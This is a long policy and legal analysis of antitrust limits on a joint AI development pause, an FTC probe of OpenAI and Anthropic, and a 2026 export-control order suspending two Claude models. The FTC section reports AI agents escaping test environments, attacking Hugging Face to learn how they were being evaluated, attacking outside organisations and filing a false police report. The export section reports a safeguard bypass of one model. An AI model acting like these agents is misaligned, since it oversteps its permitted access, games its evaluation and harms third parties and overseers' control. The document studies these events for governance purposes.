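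Cybersecurity offers a narrower precedent. In 2014 the two federal agencies issued a policy statement that companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by sharing information about cyber threats, if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. It does not cover rivals' prices, output or strategic plans, or necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate their speed of development or release dates. Under similar guidance, Ash could probably warn Birch about the hospital attack, but asking Birch to postpone a model would be riskier.

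In 2015, Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange "information or assistance" to deal with risks from frontier models. Felstead thinks the idea has considerable merit. The draft would clearly help companies warn each other, but a promise to stop work may not count as assistance.

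In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. This ruling should protect the employees' call for government action and Amodei's request for a waiver, but it would not protect companies that privately agreed to slow down while they waited for an answer.

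Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which also lets a president direct private industry, may be the antitrust protection best suited to a pause. Section 708 lets the president consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. A company that carries out such an agreement can use it as a defence against an antitrust claim. The government supervises these agreements, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

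Allowing a pause would stretch this power. The medical suppliers coordinated to get more equipment to hospitals, while AI developers would be agreeing to produce less, and officials would have to explain how that helped national defence. They would also need the president's support, and Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown.

### What the enforcers say

When the developers began discussing a joint slowdown, the agencies had no general guidance in force on collaboration between competitors. Their guidelines from 2000 had set out "safety zones" for deals they were unlikely to challenge. One covered collaborations whose participants held no more than 20% of any affected market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither would have helped the largest AI developers much, but the guidelines at least explained how officials would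 analyse less common arrangements.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the FTC, which he now chaired, and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover. Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

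The comment period closed in May, and the agencies were still working on the update in July, according to *The Prompt* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. On 17 November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking legal contributors whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance. As of December 2026, the agencies had apparently not published a replacement.

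Officials have said more in public remarks. Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development.

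Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was friendlier but also saw no need for new law. He pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement and promised a meeting to any frontier developer that brought him a concern. According to Mondaq, the department is reportedly considering updated guidance.

Their Democratic predecessors also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan said that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that "legitimate collaboration" on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

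This agreement across party lines helps the developers less than it seems to. Kanter's remark is reassuring for a company that wants to share test results, but sharing them was probably lawful anyway. It leaves open whether a joint pause is "legitimate", the question the developers' lawyers would want answered. And none of these officials, past or present, can prevent a customer from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

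On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four customers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

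According to the complaint, the companies did most of their coordinating in public on 12 September. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter as a sign that the plan began to form months earlier. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which competitors replace individual responsibility with collective restraint.

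Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts the developers' warnings about the danger but doesn't trust the companies to prevent a catastrophe among themselves. He said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements.

The plaintiffs' legal theory follows section 1 closely, but their public evidence of an agreement looks weak. Altman said that he agreed with Amodei about the need for a slower pace, but people can share an opinion without making an agreement. The promise to admit evaluators is a firmer commitment, but it does not limit output. The employees' letter was partly a request to the government, and its signatories may not have had authority to bind their employers. Private messages could provide stronger evidence, and plaintiffs may obtain them if a case survives long enough.

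The plaintiffs would also have to show that any agreement caused a loss. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, before Amodei published his essay. If a subscriber received a weaker model because of that pause, the loss came from a decision that the plaintiffs consider lawful.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). In the latest ruling reported as of December 2026, the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). The ruling keeps the four companies in the same case but does not decide whether they agreed to anything.

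### Does the law deter safety work?

Felstead's main argument for reform is that the cost and publicity of a lawsuit may deter a cautious company from cooperating on safety, even though he thinks most forms of such cooperation would survive a legal challenge. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers could work together on safety standards.

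It is hard to tell how much safety work antitrust law has prevented. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but companies also have a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from competitors. The exercise also shows that two rivals were willing to cooperate without an exemption. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for one, and Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks developers can already do more than the debate over a waiver suggests, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

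The evidence is stronger in the case of a joint pause. A few public statements were enough to get four companies sued within a week. However the judge rules on that complaint, a lawyer who advised a client to sign an actual agreement to pause would now have to expect a stronger complaint. Mondaq's article advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly and keep making their own decisions. That is sensible for companies that want to share test results, but companies that want to bind themselves to a joint pause cannot follow it, because the purpose of the pause is to stop each of them from deciding on its own to resume.

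### Who would gain from an exemption?

Critics suspect that the largest companies want protection from competitors more than from lawsuits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they accept that safety talks will take place and propose a structure for them. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model in such talks also influences whether and when its competitors can release theirs.

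The newsletter's main example is Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share technical information and get a version of Mythos that the public cannot use. Anthropic had a safety reason to restrict a model that is good at finding such flaws, but the restriction also gives members an advantage over other companies. An analysis in *ProMarket* argued that the arrangement might violate section 1, and accused AI companies of having previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

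The charge of entrenchment fits some kinds of pause much better than others. If Ash, Birch and Cedar stop work and nobody else is bound, smaller developers have time to catch up. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could help the least cautious companies do so. That is a safety problem, but it weakens the three companies' lead rather than protecting it. The three might still gain by spending less on racing each other, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

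The danger to newcomers is greater when the incumbents' standards bind everyone. Three large companies might choose tests that they can easily afford but that a start-up might need years to pass. Ferguson's remark about moats was about this combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption. It is a weaker objection to a temporary pause that binds only its signatories.

If the participants decide when the pause ends, they can prolong it whenever a slower market suits them. Leaving the decision to a government official or independent auditor with published criteria would make that harder, and newcomers could check whether the tests treated them fairly. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants strict conditions on any narrow one, so that it does not become cover for ordinary collusion. His conditions would make it easier to tell a pause that deals with a dangerous model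 from one that mainly protects the companies selling it, though they would not guarantee that a pause was necessary or long enough.

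## The Federal Trade Commission's safety investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

Amodei cited the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for developers to slow down. FTC officials took up the more ordinary question of whether companies that sell AI to the public have misled or harmed it.

### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a congressional panel event that it happened during a training run between May and July. The agents were seeking information about how OpenAI was evaluating their work. Mehta said Hugging Face repelled the attack (Keith, *Panel*, 2026), but Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agents compromised parts of the platform's production infrastructure. Both accounts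 could be true if Hugging Face drove the agents out after they had got in.

In September Altman still called this the most serious case of unexpected behaviour OpenAI had seen. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had interacted with several American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Keith reports that OpenAI said the models read only public information there and compromised nothing.

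Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. In October it added that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July. Its agents had also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

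Nothing reported so far comes near California's threshold for a catastrophe. Walker reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, but many may turn out to be harmless.

The public was already uneasy about AI. In a recent poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control.

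### What the FTC has done

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed an investigation that covers the whole industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. A senior FTC official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

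The investigation's start date is less clear. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates it to the summer, and the Associated Press (2026) repeated a New York Post report that it had run for months. A source in an early Reuters story, carried by CNA as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*, claimed that Ferguson launched it before the Hugging Face attack. Reuters later reported only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made those concerns more urgent. The later version is probably more reliable because its source is a senior official.

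The FTC also planned to question METR, which does not sell a chatbot. Reuters gives no reason, but Infobae notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. METR may therefore have evidence beyond the companies' own accounts.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators can use the marketing materials to check what each company told the public against its own records.

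Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that Anthropic was pitching its initial public offering to investors that day. In its filing, the company warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It also said it expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and the testimony demand appeared to Curi to confirm this. The demand is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because OpenAI had received the same kind of demand for documents and the FTC had not said who else must testify.

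As of 4 November the FTC had announced no lawsuit against either company and no date for the testimony. It appears to have taken no further public step by December. The commissioners would have to vote to bring a case. Only two of the five seats are filled, both by Republicans. On 1 December senators questioned Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, about his nomination to a third seat, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026).

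Several states moved faster:

- **Florida.** On 28 September the attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures.
- **A group of eight states.** On 14 October they sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.
- **California.** In November the state accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint cites the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.
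- **Arizona.** The attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other, unnamed companies over the apparent intrusion of uncontrolled agents into banks, as 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* reports. She has not said that she will bring charges.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC can act on either ground alone.

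A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any factual claim in an advertisement at the time it makes the claim.

Unfairness depends on injury instead. Under the test Congress added to the Act in 1994, the injury must be substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

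Suppose Ash, the imaginary developer from the pausing example, advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment. During a test, one of its agents gets out and breaks into Elm, a company that hosts online shops. The shops go offline for two days.

The deception case would depend on the wording of the advertisement. "Sealed" is a factual claim, and the escape is good evidence that it was false. If Ash had only promised to take safety seriously, a court might dismiss the promise as puffery, meaning vague self-praise that no reasonable buyer relies on. A claim that Ash tests its models for dangerous behaviour would still be true even if a test went badly wrong. Ash's good faith would not excuse a false claim, but the FTC would have a much stronger case if Ash kept running the advertisement after it learned of the break-in.

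An unfairness claim would concern Ash's practice of running dangerous tests without adequate containment, regardless of what Ash said. Many shopkeepers lost sales, so the injury is probably substantial. They could not have avoided it, since they had no dealings with Ash and did not know about the test. Ash would reply that such tests benefit everyone by exposing dangerous abilities before release. That is a fair defence of testing, but the FTC could accept it and still object to the poor containment. It would then weigh the injury against the money and time Ash saved by not building a better enclosure.

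Ash might also argue that it never told the agent to attack Elm. The FTC faced a similar argument when it sued the hotel company Wyndham for poor security after hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed and said that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else was the more direct cause. Ash has less of an excuse than Wyndham because the harm came from an agent it built and ran itself, not from outside criminals.

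Ferguson denies that the agents broke loose. At a Reuters event in Austin in September, he said that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and that audit trails show they "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that whoever wields it should suffer the consequences, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), a piece in the conservative outlet Townhall that shares his view.

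Ferguson's view is sound on legal responsibility but doubtful as a description of what happened. OpenAI may well have instructed its agents to break into something, but that does not mean anyone told them to break into Hugging Face. Mehta's account suggests that the agents chose that target for reasons related to their task. If they merely followed bad instructions, OpenAI could prevent similar break-ins by writing better ones. If they went beyond their instructions, OpenAI also needs containment that works when an agent does something nobody asked for. The FTC can hold a company to account in either case, so Ferguson does not need to claim that the agents only did what they were told.

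Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the panel at which Mehta spoke that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

### Where the tests fit badly

The limits of section 5 matter more because the Trump administration is relying on existing law, which Trump has said the government can use against AI companies for any harm they cause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, writes that legal experts consider liability clear in some cases, but that in others judges have not settled how far older laws apply to AI, especially when it is hard to show what a company knew or intended.

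The victim of an escaped agent may not be a consumer, which would make an unfairness case harder to bring. The consumer need not be the company's own customer, however. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld an unfairness finding against a company whose software let fraudsters write cheques on strangers' bank accounts, even though the strangers had never used the software. Courts have also treated small businesses as consumers, so Elm's shopkeepers would probably count. But an agent might break into a large company or a government database without harming any member of the public. Other laws, such as those against computer hacking, may fit that case better, although a prosecutor would usually have to prove something about the developer's state of mind.

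The FTC Act is a much worse fit for extinction risk. It covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC does not have to wait for an injury to happen, but how likely the injury must be is disputed. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that had exposed a file of patients' records, reasoning that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court suspended the order later that year and said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood.

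The commissioners' reading would suit extinction-level risk well, since even a small chance of killing everyone is an enormous expected harm. On the appeals court's reading, the FTC would probably lose even if a judge accepted Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. It would first have to persuade the judge that the estimate was reliable and that one company's conduct was responsible for a meaningful part of the risk. The court never settled the meaning of "likely". It struck down the order against LabMD in 2018 because the FTC had told the company to run a reasonable security programme without saying what that required.

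That second ruling limits what the FTC could demand of a developer. It could order Ash to disconnect its test computers from the internet, or to stop advertising them as sealed. But an order to make its models reasonably safe would be open to the same objection as the order against LabMD, and nobody yet knows how to write a precise version for a model that might escape human control. The FTC also could not expect fines to deter a large developer at the outset. ABC News notes that the agency's investigations can result in civil penalties, but under section 5 the company must usually have already broken an order or a specific rule.

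Another gap in deception law is that a developer is not deceiving its customers about the danger if it openly tells them its technology might kill them. Amodei's public warnings might therefore help Anthropic in a deception case without making its models safer.

### Does the investigation punish disclosure?

The companies announced much of what the FTC is now asking about. A developer that searches its records for escaped agents, brings in METR to study them and publishes the results gives investigators more leads than one that never looks. If disclosing problems leads to a 50-page demand and a summons for executives, other companies may look less carefully. They may also hesitate to let in evaluators who could later have to testify about what they saw, which would undermine the one part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to carry out.

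The argument for the FTC's investigation is that a company's public safety claims must be true. Customers cannot inspect a training run, so they rely on what the developer tells them. If disclosure protected a company from investigation, it could advertise sealed tests for years and then avoid the consequences by admitting that they had leaked.

The timing is a partial defence for the FTC. If the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure in July, the disclosure cannot have caused it. But the October demands plainly cover the incidents, so the companies' reports have at least given the FTC more to investigate.

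The disclosures were also less voluntary than they might appear. OpenAI identified its agents after Hugging Face had fought them off, and it could hardly count on Hugging Face to keep quiet. Infobae cites Ars Technica's finding that both companies had delayed some incident notices. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework in which it promised transparency even when an incident's importance was still uncertain. In October a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs told all AI companies to report incidents immediately. A reporting duty makes it riskier to hide a known incident, but a company can still avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

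The strength of the objection depends on which charge the FTC brings. A deception case would threaten honest companies least, because an accurate report of a breach corrects a false impression, and a developer can protect itself in future by advertising only what it can prove. An unfairness case would threaten them more, because the FTC could use a company's own report to prove the injury, even if the company had published it promptly.

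American aviation regulators have faced the same problem. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional rule violations to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, though the regulator may still find that they broke the rules. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar promise to AI developers would protect a company whose agent probed an outside website without doing damage, but the FTC could still pursue a serious break-in or a false advertisement.

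## The June 2026 export-control order against two Claude models

The FTC spent months gathering evidence without publicly ordering any developer to change a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. Officials feared that hackers and foreign intelligence services would misuse the models, but they did not claim that the models might cause human extinction.

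### Testing by invitation

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), he had planned to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency uses these tests to identify "covered frontier models". The three departments must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials may help choose.

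The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. But the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

The order gives CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce, only a small role. The other departments must consult Commerce through the head of the institute that houses CAISI, but CAISI itself makes no decisions. It can examine a model if the developer agrees, try to defeat the model's safeguards and report the results, but other officials can still act against a model that does well.

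### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that seem to seek help with hacking and answers that seem to give it.

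Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then reported a narrower way to bypass the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

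Accounts differ on what happened next. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export control only after the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention such a request and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

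Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Within hours the company had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

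### How a model used at home becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. Technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include people on temporary work visas, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

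Suppose a British engineer on such a visa works at a bank in Chicago that subscribes to Fable. She asks Fable a question, and an American data centre sends back the answer. On Commerce's reading, Anthropic has exported Fable to Britain and needed a licence to do so. If an American colleague in the same office asks the same question, Anthropic needs no licence.

Anthropic could not tell these two users apart because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped the engineer, who was in Chicago. Checking the customer's identity would not have worked either, because the customer was the bank. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such a control can also reach automated tools that send a foreign employee's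 requests to the model.

A violation could bring criminal as well as civil penalties, so with 90 minutes to act, switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply. With more notice, Anthropic might have kept them running for some Americans, but it would have had to check the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through an employer's software. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

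### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The bureau does not have to issue a general rule or ask for public comment first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

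- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)**, part of the regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

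The regulation fits the letter poorly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreign persons from every country. Commerce could defend the broader scope by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account in London under a false name, but the officer might also pose as an American, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving its technology. The engineer in Chicago sees the model's answers but never its weights, the numbers learned in training that she would need to run her own copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

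Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers of copying Claude's abilities this way. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good answer for a single engineer. It is less convincing for an organised campaign of millions of questions, but Commerce could have addressed that with a much narrower order.

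Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a theory closer to what the government feared. Some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools that the regulations cover. Commerce could then justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Fable's safeguards failed to block those answers. Even on this theory, whether the order was legal depends on how serious the bypass was.

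### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic said that in the Amazon report Fable had identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

Exploit code is useful to an attacker, so Sacks's description has some basis. But how much the code matters depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

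These were the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government appears to have published no technical evidence that would let outsiders check its side.

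Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase, and strong safeguards can still have holes. But if the paraphrase is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached this view, so Lutnick may have disregarded it or acted before his testers had finished.

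Some critics thought Anthropic had only itself to blame, because it had earlier called a Mythos model too dangerous for broad release. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). This is a fair reply to complaints about the restriction on Mythos, but a less fair one to complaints about the restriction on Fable, which Anthropic had built to keep Mythos's hacking abilities from the public.

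### How the order ended

Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but the government knew who would be using it.

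On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to the public the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the three commitments listed in Lutnick's letter:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and address them without waiting to be asked.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
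- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The company had also trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers, and it would supply computing power for their research.

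The dispute was about one bypass, but Commerce got more than a fix. Anthropic also made promises about models it had not yet built, with a standing threat if it failed to keep them. Anthropic probably welcomed some of these promises. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. But he wanted a rule that would apply to every developer, and the letter applied only to Anthropic.

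### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI also agreed to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It previewed the model's abilities for officials, then released it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks. Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

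There is no sign that a legal order backed the request. The arrangement resembled the voluntary framework in Trump's executive order, which officials still had five weeks to finish designing. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models after reportedly refusing a similar request.

After the order of 12 June, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That overstated the law, since no statute or regulation required such permission for models in general, but it was a fairly accurate prediction of how the next large release would go.

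### Speed, secrecy and no hearing

The main advantage of an "is informed" letter is speed. If a jailbreak did enable a public chatbot to hack skillfully, attackers could share the jailbreak online within hours, and a government that had to write a regulation first would act months too late. The government also has a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing the evidence could teach people how to repeat the attack.

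But the letter withheld the details even from Anthropic, which already had the model and would have to fix it. The public learned the legal grounds only when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Anthropic had no chance to dispute the evidence before a neutral official, and it could show that rival models produced the same results only after its own had gone offline.

The lack of a hearing was more worrying because the government and the company were already in conflict. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude, publicly celebrated the order. The administration reportedly did not plan to place similar controls on models with comparable abilities. These facts do not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, since Amazon's report concerned Fable in particular. A hearing would have forced officials to explain why they were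 treating Fable differently.

Courts offered little immediate help. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion, a legal-technology start-up, made the first argument when it sued on 23 June. It had been building Fable into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access under the order, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

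Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a ruling was no longer urgent, and no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. It had filed for a stock-market listing, which a long dispute with the government could have endangered. Officials can therefore threaten another developer with the same power, even though a court might find its use unlawful.

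Foreign customers had done nothing wrong and had no part in the negotiations. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and the order interrupted that defensive work. The French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. He is probably right about the motive, but that is little comfort to customers who lost the service.

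The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks, and some of them may have been the people best able to repair the safeguards. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that such orders would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American developers and return to China. One short episode is weak evidence for that, but a researcher choosing where to work might reasonably worry about losing access to her own project.

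### The case for a statute

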